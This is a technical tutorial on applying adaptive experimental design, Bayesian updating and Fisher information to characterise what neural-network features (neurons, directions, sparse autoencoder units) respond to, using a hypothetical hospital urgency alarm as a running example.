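# Adaptive experimental design for characterizing neural network features

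## Features, probing inputs and what a query costs

Adaptive experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose each measurement based on the results so far. An audiologist uses a simple form of it when she plays a fainter tone after each tone the patient hears. Someone auditing a neural network can use it to find out what one of the network's internal features responds to. She can feed the network any text and read the result, but the possible texts are endless and some measurements cost money, so she has to decide what to try next.

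A feature here is a quantity inside the network whose value seems to track a property of the input, such as rudeness or the presence of a bug in code. A probing input is an input the auditor picks or writes to see how the feature responds. A query is one paid measurement.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder units

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The simplest unit to study is the neuron. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, contains a small feed-forward network called an MLP, and a neuron is one hidden unit of that network. It outputs one number per token, called its activation.

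A direction is a fixed vector $v$ with the same dimension as the activation vector $h(x)$ for an input $x$. The dot product $v \cdot h(x)$ is again one number per token, and it grows as $h(x)$ points further along $v$. A neuron is the special case where $v$ picks out a single coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer.

Many researchers moved away from neurons because, as the AI company Anthropic (2023) argued, a lot of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The stock example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The replacement was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activation vectors out of a few parts at a time. Each of its units computes

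$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and the autoencoder then approximates $h(x)$ by a constant plus the sum of $f_i(x)\,d_i$, with one learned direction $d_i$ for each unit. Its training penalises both poor reconstruction and large activations, so most units stay at zero on most tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million units on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token.

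Recent work has weakened the case against neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in one open language model have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. He warned that the estimate depends on how many of the weak activations are counted. A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) disputed that models are this tidy, finding that the number of neurons a model needs per token grows with model size, from about 14,000 to about 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family.

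The outcome of this argument matters little for experimental design, because whether the feature is a neuron, a direction or an autoencoder unit, the auditor has one number per token and wants to know what determines it.

### How a feature gets its description

The usual method is to run a large body of text through the network and examine the passages where the feature fired most strongly. Nowadays a language model examines them and writes a sentence or so about what they have in common. Another model then uses that description to predict where the feature will fire in passages that weren't used to write it.

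The strongest examples are not a representative sample, though. For one feature that Templeton and colleagues studied, nearly all the passages with the strongest activations are about the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker activations come from passages about other bridges, tourist attractions and San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on that work, objected that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming it after its best examples gives a false sense of security. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 500 features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were crisp, but they lost accuracy on weaker activations faster than descriptions written from a sample of the whole range.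 The broader samples, however, sometimes led to descriptions too vague to mean much. As a compromise, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations.

A feature's weak firings may often matter little to a model's predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This is a reasonable justification for ignoring weak firings when studying how the model works. But an auditor who wants to use the feature as an alarm shouldn't ignore them, because she has to know where the alarm starts, and borderline cases of the property may well show up as weak firings.

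The other gap is worse, because a list of passages that fire a feature cannot include one on which the feature should have fired but did not. To find such misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 passages that fire a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those fired the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored high on the standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations probably don't explain most of the misses, since human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of real firing passages. The 6% figure is for fairly easy features, because the researchers sampled 10,000 and kept only the 2,061 that fired often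 enough and still fired on short excerpts.

The pattern a unit seems to respond to can also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of BERT, an early language model. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and recounted historical events, and in novels, they described people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of coats and briefcases. Each list looked convincing on its own. Across the neurons that the team annotated, four corpora yielded an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Autoencoder units have a similar problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored such units on two collections of general web text. The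 ten best-scoring units on each collection overlapped less than expected by chance, at least with the scoring method that has a model simulate activations token by token.

A description of a feature based on its top activations is a guess. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) therefore store the description with the feature as a hypothesis and test it using held-out examples, altered prompts and interventions. Which tests to run remains an open question.

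### Fixed, random and adaptive designs

In a fixed design, the auditor chooses all her probing inputs before she sees any results. In a random design, she draws them at random from some collection. In an adaptive design, she uses each result to help choose the next input.

Suppose that messages come in 16 levels of rudeness, and that a feature fires at some unknown level and at every level above it. The auditor knows that it fires at level 16, and we assume for now that it responds without error. The cut-off could then be any of the 16 levels. If she tests the levels in order from the bottom and stops at the first firing, she needs 8.4 queries on average and 15 at worst. If she draws levels at random without repeats, she needs 10.3 on average to be certain of the cut-off. A fixed set of four levels, say 3, 6, 9 and 12, leaves three or four candidates that it can't distinguish. Halving always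 takes four queries. She tests level 8, then level 4 if the feature fired or level 12 if it didn't, and continues in the same way, with each result ruling out half of the remaining candidates.

Halving saves queries only if two conditions hold, and real features don't fully meet either. First, the result at one level has to help predict the results at other levels. If the 16 items were unrelated kinds of text, she would have to try all 16. Second, the results have to be free of noise. If a quirk of wording makes the feature fire at level 8, plain halving continues the search in the wrong half and never returns to the right one.

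The main advantage of random sampling is that it requires neither condition. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the feature fires in the collection, but it can easily miss rare events. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a feature with two unrelated triggers, mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, that fires on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would miss such a feature about 90% of the time, and the auditor would need about 30,000 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once.

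Interpretability researchers already work adaptively, by hand. Templeton and colleagues noticed a unit that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it fired on those too. They then tried a misspelling in ordinary English, in case the unit detected typos in general, and it did not fire. It did fire on code that divides by zero and code that passes an invalid value to a function, neither of which contains a typo. They concluded that the unit represents a broad variety of errors in code. Five or six well-chosen inputs ruled out two natural interpretations, which a list of top examples might never have done. But the researchers chose those inputs based on their own ideas of what else the unit could be, so they did not test interpretations they hadn't thought of.

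### Uncertainty before and after a query

To calculate which input to try next rather than guess, the auditor has to write down what she does not know. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that all interpretability research should work this way. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They want researchers to treat an explanation of a network as a parameter to estimate from data, with a stated uncertainty.

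In the Bayesian version, the auditor starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possible answer before the query. In the rudeness example, it could be 1/16 for each cut-off. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result under each possible answer. Suppose the feature is now a little unreliable, firing 90% of the time at or above its cut-off and 10% of the time below it. If it fires at level 8, the likelihood is 0.9 for each cut-off from 1 to 8 and 0.1 for each cut-off from 9 to 16. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the total to 1 gives the posterior, the probabilities after the query. Each cut-off from 1 to 8 now has a probability of 11.25%, and each from 9 to 16 has 1.25%. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next query. Because no cut-off's probability has dropped to zero, later results can still correct a misleading one.

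Entropy measures how spread out such a set of probabilities is. The formula is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

in units called bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Sixteen equally likely cut-offs have an entropy of 4 bits, which is why four perfect yes-or-no answers suffice. With the unreliable feature, the firing at level 8 brings the entropy down from 4 bits to about 3.47, so the noise has cost the auditor nearly half of what the answer was worth.

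### What a query costs

The query that takes the least compute is a forward pass on existing text, during which the auditor records the activation. A single pass gives activations for every feature. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through their models, which gave them data for whole autoencoders of up to 262,000 units.

Ratings cost more, because a person or a model has to judge whether each passage has the property in question, and has to do so again for every property. At 2024 prices, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of checking one feature's description against 100 passages at about 0.6 cents with an open model and 5.5 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most expensive method, in which Claude predicts the activation token by token, came to more than two dollars. Human ratings are scarcer still. The same project set out to describe millions of features and collected human ratings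 for 81 descriptions. Newly written inputs fall in the same price range as ratings, since a person or a model has to write them and somebody should check that they contain what they are supposed to.

In an intervention, researchers change a feature inside the running network and observe the effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues clamped their code-error feature to three times its maximum on a correct program, and the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. Each such query tests one feature at one strength. The intervention test of Paulo and colleagues requires two generated texts per prompt, one with the change and one without, and another model to read them. Wu and Che also run unrelated prompts to check for side effects, which takes more compute.

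Forward passes take so little compute that a model can process a whole corpus within a day. Choosing inputs is therefore unnecessary when the corpus covers the question and the labels need no manual work. For example, a few lines of code can label every token as Arabic script or not, so an auditor testing whether a feature responds to Arabic script should run the model on the whole corpus and count how often the feature activates on each kind of token.

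Most properties that an auditor cares about do not come with ready-made labels. Suppose a property occurs in one passage in 10,000 and the feature activates on half of those cases. An auditor who reads passages at random from those where the feature is silent will read about 20,000 for each miss found. Running more forward passes does not help, because they don't show whether a silent passage is a miss or was rightly ignored. Choosing which inputs to rate can reduce the number of ratings needed, and an audit with a fixed budget has little alternative.

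A corpus may also lack inputs that activate a feature. In the 10 million tokens of web text that Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of the units of one large autoencoder never fired. A corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data reduced that to 1%, so a better corpus solves some of the problem. But even a very large corpus can lack the strongest inputs. Tigges and colleagues used neuron descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists kinds of input on which the recent findings about neurons still need to be tested, including gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. An ordinary corpus may contain few of these, so researchers would have to write the rest.

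The objection doesn't apply to interventions, because existing text doesn't contain their results. In practice, an auditor can combine queries that take few resources with more demanding ones. The auditor can run the corpus first, then use the activations to decide which few hundred passages to rate and which handful to use for interventions.

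## Stating the question: which property of the feature, on which shifted inputs

The auditor can't pick the next input until she has decided what she wants to know. In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs a language model over its records, and an auditor has found a feature that seems to track medical urgency. Its description, "medically urgent situations", comes from clinicians' notes. The hospital now wants to use the feature to flag urgent messages from patients, who write in the first person, misspell drug names and often leave the important symptom to the last line. A nurse can score any text for urgency, from 0 for a question about parking to 10 for someone who can't breathe, but her time is limited. So far the feature has fired on every note the nurse scored 8 or higher and on none she scored 3 or lower. Between those scores, it fires on some notes and not on others.

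### What the auditor might want to know

If she wants to know where the alarm starts, her target is the response curve, which gives the probability $p(u)$ that the feature fires at urgency $u$. Statisticians often assume an S-shaped curve such as

$$p(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(u-\theta)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold, the level at which the feature fires half the time, and $k$ sets the slope, which is how steeply firing rises there. To estimate $\theta$, she should test messages from the middle of the scale, where she can't predict the result. To estimate $k$, she has to test levels a little below and above the threshold, because at $u = \theta$ the formula gives one half whatever $k$ is. Messages that score 10 are nearly useless for estimating either number, but she needs them to estimate the lapse rate, the share of clear cases in which the feature still fails to fire.

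The hospital may care more about how many alarms it will get. The target is then the feature's mean activation or firing rate over the patients' messages, which depends on the mix of messages as much as on the feature. Suppose the feature fires on 1% of texts with scores from 0 to 4, 50% of those from 5 to 7 and 98% of those from 8 to 10. If the clinicians' notes split 50:30:20 between these bands, the feature fires on about 35% of them. If the patients' messages split 80:15:5, it fires on about 13%. To estimate an average like this, a random message from the patients' inbox is a sensible next query, even if she could probably guess the result.

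If the feature's firing depends on message length as well as urgency, the auditor can map urgency against length and ask where the boundary of the firing region is. Testing messages far from that boundary, on either side, adds little information about where it is.

She may instead want to test the written description. She should count misses and false alarms separately, because overall agreement, the share of messages on which the description correctly predicts whether the feature fires, can be high even if the feature never fires. If 5% of messages are urgent, a description that predicts firing only on urgent messages would still be right about 95% of them. If she also has a rival description, for instance that the feature responds to emergency vocabulary, she can choose between the two faster by testing messages for which they make different predictions, such as "no hurry, but my left arm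 went numb an hour ago", than by testing random ones.

An existence claim is that at least one case exists, for example that some harmless message sets off the alarm. One example proves it, so she should try the most promising candidates first, however unrepresentative they are. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) calls such an example a "witness". One counterexample refutes a universal claim, such as that the feature fires on every message about chest pain, but she can prove it only by checking every such message. Patients can always write new ones, so she would do better to ask whether the feature misses fewer than, say, 1% of messages about chest pain. That rate is again an average, and she has to specify which messages she is averaging over.

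### What makes a feature fire, and what it does to the output

All of these targets concern what makes the feature fire. Finding out how the feature affects the model's output requires interventions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows that a neuron's selectivity for a concept can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. In an audit of 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, clamping one of the MLP neurons most selective for a concept such as Paris made the output worse and did not bring up the concept. Adding a direction computed from whole activation vectors did steer the model towards it.

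Wu and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English. They first ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions and switched off the top ones. Switching off the "Chinese" neurons hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models, but switching off the "English" neurons hurt English significantly more in only five. When they instead ranked neurons in nine of the models by how strongly they fire on each language, the effect was significant for each language in seven of the nine. So the neurons that fire most on English are a poor guide to which neurons the model needs for English.

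The hospital's alarm depends only on whether the feature fires. However precisely the auditor measured the response curve, the hospital could not learn from it whether the feature makes the model answer urgent messages differently.

### Where the randomness comes from

A response curve consists of probabilities, but the network itself involves no chance. The same message gives the same activation every time, and running it a thousand times adds nothing. The randomness comes from the choice of message. Thousands of possible messages deserve a 6 for urgency, and they differ in wording, length, spelling, layout and whatever else the patient brings up. These differences are nuisance variation: they leave the urgency unchanged but may alter the activation. If $n$ stands for everything about a message except its urgency, then

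$$p(u) = \Pr_{n \sim N(u)}\left[a(u, n) > t\right],$$

where $a$ is the activation and $t$ is the level that counts as firing. For an autoencoder unit, $t$ is usually zero, and for a neuron or a direction the auditor has to pick it. $N(u)$ is the collection of wordings and contexts from which she draws messages of urgency $u$. It is her choice, and a different choice gives a different curve.

Suppose that at urgency 7 the feature fires on 90% of messages in plain prose but only 50% of messages sent through a web form with headings. If half of all patients use the form, the probability of firing at urgency 7 is 70%. If one in ten does, it is 86%. An auditor who tests 100 messages in plain prose will report about 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Anyone who assumes that this small error also applies to messages from the form will be misled.

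Formats do shift features in practice. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered each of 1,000 English prompts in six ways. Two were small edits to the punctuation or individual words, and the others changed the context or presentation, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence or wrapping the prompt in a format. In 27 autoencoders across eight models, they compared activations at the same token before and after, and selected the features that changed a lot and mostly in one direction. In all 27, the changes were larger for new contexts and formats than for small edits. Because Mei and Ma selected the features that changed most, their results do not show how many features are sensitive to format.

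The changes also tend to repeat. The features Mei and Ma selected moved in the expected direction 95% of the time on versions of the alterations not used for selection, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool. The auditor therefore can't treat the effect of format as random error that averages out over many messages. If all her test messages share a format, they may share its error, and adding more of them won't give her any more information about other formats.

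The nurse's scores are somewhat noisy too. If she would give the same message a 5 on Monday and a 7 on Friday, the feature's firing will seem to rise less steeply with her scores than it does with true urgency.

### Three meanings of a modest shift

The auditor also has to specify how much the patients' messages may differ from the clinicians' notes. If they differ enough, nothing she learned from the notes is guaranteed to hold for the messages. A "modest" shift can mean at least three things, each of which requires different queries.

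One is reweighting: the target contains the same kinds of input as the source, in other proportions. If $P$ is the source distribution and $Q$ the target, the condition is

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \le c \quad \text{for every kind of input } x,$$

with $c$ no more than a few units. In the example with three bands of urgency, the ratios are 1.6, 0.5 and 0.25, so $c$ is 1.6. Everything that occurs among the messages then also occurs among the notes, and the auditor can correct for the proportions, at the price of some extra queries.

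The condition refers to kinds of input because no patient's message matches a clinician's note word for word, so the ratio for complete texts is infinite. The condition makes sense only after she has decided which attributes of a text to compare.

A shift can also change the format or language of an input without changing the property. For example, the urgency stays the same when a translator turns a note into Spanish, or when a patient describes in plain words what a clinician would abbreviate. She has to test whether the activation also stays the same, and the efficient way is to write the same case in both forms.

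Finally, the target may include levels of the graded property that the source lacks. For example, clinicians may write no notes about trivial complaints, which patients write about every day, so levels 0 to 2 would be missing from the source. If the feature does not fire at levels 3 and 4, it probably does not fire at level 1 either, but this assumes that firing rises steadily with urgency, which may be false. Tian and colleagues mention feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not fire because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires instead. Similarly, an urgency feature could fail to fire on heart attacks if a more specific feature for cardiac emergencies fired instead.

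### When evidence from the source carries over

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a theorem about when a conclusion from one distribution holds on another. Each input has $n$ attributes. A true rule $f$ and a hypothesis $h$ that fits the source data both classify each input as yes or no, and each depends on at most $k$ of the attributes. In an audit, $f$ determines whether the feature fires and $h$ is the written description.

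Let $A$ be the set of attributes that either $f$ or $h$ depends on. The theorem requires the source and the target to overlap on $A$ and lets them differ in any way on everything else. The measure of overlap is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \inf_{E:\; Q_A(E) \ge \varepsilon} \frac{P_A(E)}{Q_A(E)},$$

where $E$ ranges over all sets of attribute values that make up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the target. If $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is at least $r$, no such set is more than $1/r$ times as common in the target as in the source. A density ratio of at most $c$ on these attributes guarantees that $r$ can be $1/c$. Suppose now that $h$ matches $f$ on $m$ random source examples, with

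$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k \log n}{r\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta r \varepsilon}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $h$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target. $C$ is a constant, and $d$ measures how flexible the hypotheses are once the attributes are fixed.

To prove this, suppose $h$ is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target. Whether it is wrong depends only on the attributes in $A$, so the same errors must make up at least $r\varepsilon$ of the source. A sample of size $m$ is large enough that $h$ would almost certainly have failed on at least one example. With $c = 3$, the auditor needs roughly three times as many examples as she would without a shift. Not knowing in advance which attributes matter adds surprisingly few examples, because going from 10 candidate attributes to 1,000 only triples the term $k \log n$.

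A hypothesis that fits the source can fail on the target even when the two distributions overlap on the attributes that $f$ uses. Aaronson and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true rule is attribute 1, and attribute 2 is absent from every source example. The hypothesis "exactly one of the two is present" fits the source perfectly, but it is always wrong on the target if attribute 2 is present in every example there. An auditor is more likely to meet the reverse problem, in which the description mentions only urgency but the feature also needs clinical vocabulary to fire. Every note contains such vocabulary, so the description fits the notes perfectly, but the feature does not fire on urgent messages that patients write in their own words.

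The theorem can't certify the hospital's alarm. The auditor can read off which attributes the description uses, but which ones the feature uses is what she is trying to find out. The examples must also be random draws from the source, so the guarantee does not directly cover inputs that she chose adaptively. And the description has to fit the source without error, which real descriptions seldom do. A further theorem in the paper allows errors and bounds the error on the target by

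$$\frac{\mathrm{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \varepsilon,$$

where opt is the lowest error that any hypothesis achieves on the source, and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target errors for a single hypothesis. If opt is 2%, $\lambda$ is 5% and $r$ is one third, the bound is 21% plus $\varepsilon$, too loose for an alarm.

The theorem is more useful as a guide to what to test. The description also holds for messages if the feature does not respond to whatever changes between notes and messages, so she should list those changes and test them one at a time on cases of equal urgency. She might then ask at what urgency the feature fires half the time on the messages patients sent last year, with each kind of message in its actual proportion, and whether that level differs by more than one point between plain prose and the web form.

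### What happens to features on new inputs

Some of a feature's apparent quality disappears on new inputs even without a shift. Researchers usually find a feature by searching thousands of candidates for the one that best separates two sets of texts, so the separation they measure on those texts is partly luck. Wu and colleagues measured this effect for neurons selective for a concept, using $d'$, the distance between the average activations with and without the concept, in standard deviations. In a representative model, $d'$ was about 6 on the sentences used for selection and about 2 on other sentences. If both sets of activations follow normal distributions of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them is wrong about 0.1% of the time at a $d'$ of 6 and 16% of the time at a $d'$ of 2. For several concepts, the selected neuron did no better on the other sentences than neurons chosen for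 made-up concepts. The auditor should therefore measure the feature's baseline performance on notes that weren't used to select it. Otherwise she will mistake this loss for an effect of the shift to patients' messages.

The mildest real shift changes the words but keeps the meaning, as in the imitation test that Tian and colleagues ran on 29 autoencoders for one layer of the model Gemma 2 2B. On average, 92 to 94% of imitations activated the feature in autoencoders with about 65,000 units, compared with 85 to 87% in those with about a million. Larger autoencoders also did worse in the seven other designs the team tried. An auditor who switches to a larger autoencoder to get more specific features may therefore get less reliable ones.

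These percentages are probabilities over one kind of nuisance variation, the wordings that GPT-4.1-mini produces. The imitations reused little of the originals' wording, and only 3.1% of imitation-original pairs shared a run of five or more tokens, a slightly lower rate than among pairs of originals. Even so, a patient's message probably differs more from a clinician's note than an imitation differs from its original. The averages also leave out the rare and context-dependent features that the test excludes, which made up 51% of the total at the smaller size and 79% at the larger.

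The audit by Wu and colleagues provides the cleanest test of a change of format, using number neurons. They gave each model the prompt "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40, and recorded how strongly each MLP neuron responded. In all 17 models, the best neuron tracked the number with a correlation between 0.68 and 0.98 on numbers that were not used to select it.

The shape of the curves depended on how they picked the neurons. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, every top neuron rose or fell steadily. A neuron that peaks at 18 and falls off on both sides has a low linear correlation, so this ranking would rarely select it. When they instead ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted them, up to 43% of a model's top 30 neurons were bell-shaped, though six models, five from the Qwen family, had none in the top 30. Further down the list, every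 model had bell-shaped number neurons.

The curve's shape matters a great deal for a search like the one for the rudeness cut-off, because halving assumes that a feature inactive at one level is inactive at every lower level. If the curve is bell-shaped, an inactive feature could mean that the level is too low or too high, and the search may discard the half that contains the peak. An auditor who found her feature by correlating activations with urgency scores has already favoured features whose activation changes steadily with urgency, so the curve's shape on the notes from her search is weak evidence that urgency features in general behave that way.

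Wu and colleagues then replaced the digits with words, such as "seventeen" for "17", and checked whether the bell-shaped neurons kept their curves. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the digit and word curves was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons in the same models. In the Qwen models, the average ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. So some of these neurons respond to the size of a number however it is written, while others respond largely to particular digits. The auditor would need a stricter test, because correlation ignores differences in scale. A neuron that responded half as strongly to words as to digits could still have a correlation of 1, but an alarm with a fixed cut-off would miss many of the words.

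New combinations of familiar attributes are harder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) studied them using artificial data with known concepts. Each example had a few active concepts, and a linear map compressed it into fewer dimensions, much as a language model is thought to do. The training data left out certain combinations. For instance, concept 1 might appear with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The task was to tell from the compressed data whether concept 1 was strongly active.

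An algorithm that knew the true direction of each concept got about 97% right on the missing combinations, so the compressed data contained the necessary information. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the compressed data, got 83% with up to 500 concepts. An older method that learns the directions and then solves for the active concepts separately for each input reached 92%. Sparse autoencoders offered no consistent advantage over the probe. Giving a trained autoencoder a better algorithm for reading off the concepts hardly helped, because the directions it had learned were wrong. If concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in training, a probe or an autoencoder can track concept 2 instead of concept 1, which works equally well until one appears without the other.

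This failure has so far appeared only in artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran their methods on two real language models, but with familiar combinations of concepts, since no public benchmark withholds combinations in natural text. The hospital could still be at risk. Clinicians' notes contain plenty of urgent cases and plenty of first-person speech, mostly quotations from routine visits, but urgent cases in the first person may be almost absent. Each attribute would then look well covered by itself, but the overlap theorem is about the joint distribution of the attributes, for which the ratio would be enormous. A few early queries on urgent first-person messages would be worthwhile.

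Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, looked at the activation space as a whole. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, they found the 64 directions that carry most of the activations' energy on a given kind of text, which they call the active subspace. They then compared the text on which they had trained their autoencoders with newer web pages, company financial filings and prompts designed to make models hallucinate. The active subspace rotated, slightly for the web pages and a lot for the other two. The "faithfulness gap" measures how far the main directions of the autoencoder's dictionary lie from the subspace that the model uses on the new text:

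$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F.$$

Each $\Pi$ is the matrix that projects onto one of the two subspaces, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With 64 directions, the gap $\Delta$ runs from 0, when the subspaces coincide, to about 11.3, when they are perpendicular. A transcoder is a relative of the autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input. For one on GPT-2, the gap was 5.9 on the original text, 6.2 on newer web pages and 9.8 on financial filings. The overlap fell from 73% on the original text to 25% on the filings. Most of the ordinary autoencoder's misalignment was present before the shift, since its gap was already 9.8 on its own kind of text and rose only to 11.0 on the filings.

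Lim and colleagues propose a repair that rotates the dictionary towards the new subspace and refits it, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations and a few seconds of computing. The repair can change what a feature seems to do. For a GPT-2 prompt whose next word should be "American", the total amount by which three features favoured nationality words over other words rose from −0.55 with the old dictionary to +1.39 with the new one. But the repair changes only the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns features back into activation vectors, so every feature still fires on the same inputs with the same strength, and the urgency feature would still miss any patient's message it missed before.

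## How informative one query is: Fisher information and expected information gain

The auditor now knows what she wants to estimate, such as the urgency at which the feature fires half the time on patients' messages. She still has to choose which messages to test, and some are far more informative than others. Statisticians mostly rank candidate inputs by one of two scores, Fisher information or expected information gain. Fisher information works well once she has a rough idea of the response curve, and expected information gain also works when she has almost none. With enough data, the two scores favour the same inputs.

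### Fisher information for a response curve

Fisher information measures how sharply the expected data from a query distinguish nearby values of an unknown number. If the feature fires with probability $p$, and $p$ depends on an unknown number $\beta$, one yes-or-no result carries the information

$$I_\beta = \frac{(\partial p/\partial \beta)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The numerator is large when a small change in $\beta$ would change the firing probability a lot. The denominator is the variance of the result, so noise reduces the information. Atkinson and Woods (2015) use the same ratio of squared derivative to variance for counts and continuous measurements in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*. Information from independent queries adds up, and after many queries the standard error of a good estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information.

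For the S-shaped curve $p(u) = 1/(1+e^{-k(u-\theta)})$, the derivatives are $-k\,p(1-p)$ with respect to the threshold $\theta$ and $(u-\theta)\,p(1-p)$ with respect to $k$. Squaring them and dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives

$$I_\theta = k^2\,p(1-p), \qquad I_k = (u-\theta)^2\,p(1-p).$$

A query gives the most information about the threshold where the feature fires 50% of the time. The result is least predictable there, which reduces the information, but the curve is also steepest, which increases it by more. Information about the slope is zero at the threshold and peaks on either side of it, at $k(u-\theta) = \pm 2.40$, where the feature fires about 8% or 92% of the time.

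Suppose the urgency feature has a threshold of 6 and a $k$ of 1.5. Messages with an urgency of 6 are then best for estimating the threshold, and messages at 4.4 or 7.6 are best for estimating the slope. If the auditor already knows $k$, she can estimate the threshold from 100 messages at level 6 with a standard error of about 0.13 points. At level 3.4, the feature fires on only 2% of messages, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.0196 instead of 0.25, and she needs about 13 times as many messages for the same precision. If she doesn't know $k$, she can't determine the threshold from any number of messages at level 3.4 alone, because a shallow curve with a high threshold and a steep curve with a lower one can both pass through 2% at that level.

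To estimate both numbers, she needs at least two levels. The information from one query is now a matrix,

$$I(u) = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} k^2 & -k(u-\theta)\\ -k(u-\theta) & (u-\theta)^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and a design's information matrix $M$ is the average of $I(u)$ over its queries. A D-optimal design has the largest possible determinant of $M$, which gives the smallest joint confidence region for the two numbers. If half of the queries lie a distance $z$ above the threshold and half the same distance below it, with $z$ in units of $1/k$, the determinant is proportional to $[z\,p(1-p)]^2$. That is largest at $z = 1.54$, where the feature fires 17.6% of the time at the lower level and 82.4% at the upper one. For the urgency feature, these levels are almost exactly 5 and 7. The choice doesn't depend on the units, so she would pick the same messages if the nurse scored urgency from 0 to 100.

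None of these levels is where the feature responds most strongly. *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design* (Paninski, 2005) makes a similar point about experiments on living neurons, where researchers often search for the stimulus that makes a cell fire most. In its simulation of a cell with one preferred stimulus, presenting that stimulus gave the least information about which stimulus the cell preferred. The same applies to the number neurons with bell-shaped response curves. To find which number such a neuron prefers, the auditor should test numbers on the flanks of the curve, where the response changes fastest, rather than at the top, where the curve is flat.

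### What a yes-or-no record loses

The network returns an activation rather than a yes or no. If the activation at urgency $u$ has mean $\mu(u)$ and normally distributed noise with a constant standard deviation $\sigma$, one reading carries the information

$$I_\theta = \frac{(\partial\mu/\partial\theta)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

An auditor who records only whether the activation exceeded a cut-off throws some of this away. Let $\eta$ be the distance from the cut-off to the mean activation, in standard deviations. The formula that Atkinson and Woods give for yes-or-no data with normal noise implies that she keeps a fraction

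$$\frac{\varphi(\eta)^2}{\Phi(\eta)\,[1-\Phi(\eta)]}$$

of the information, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. At the cut-off, the fraction is $2/\pi$, or 64%, so she needs 1.57 times as many messages. Two standard deviations away she keeps 13%, and three standard deviations away only 1.5%.

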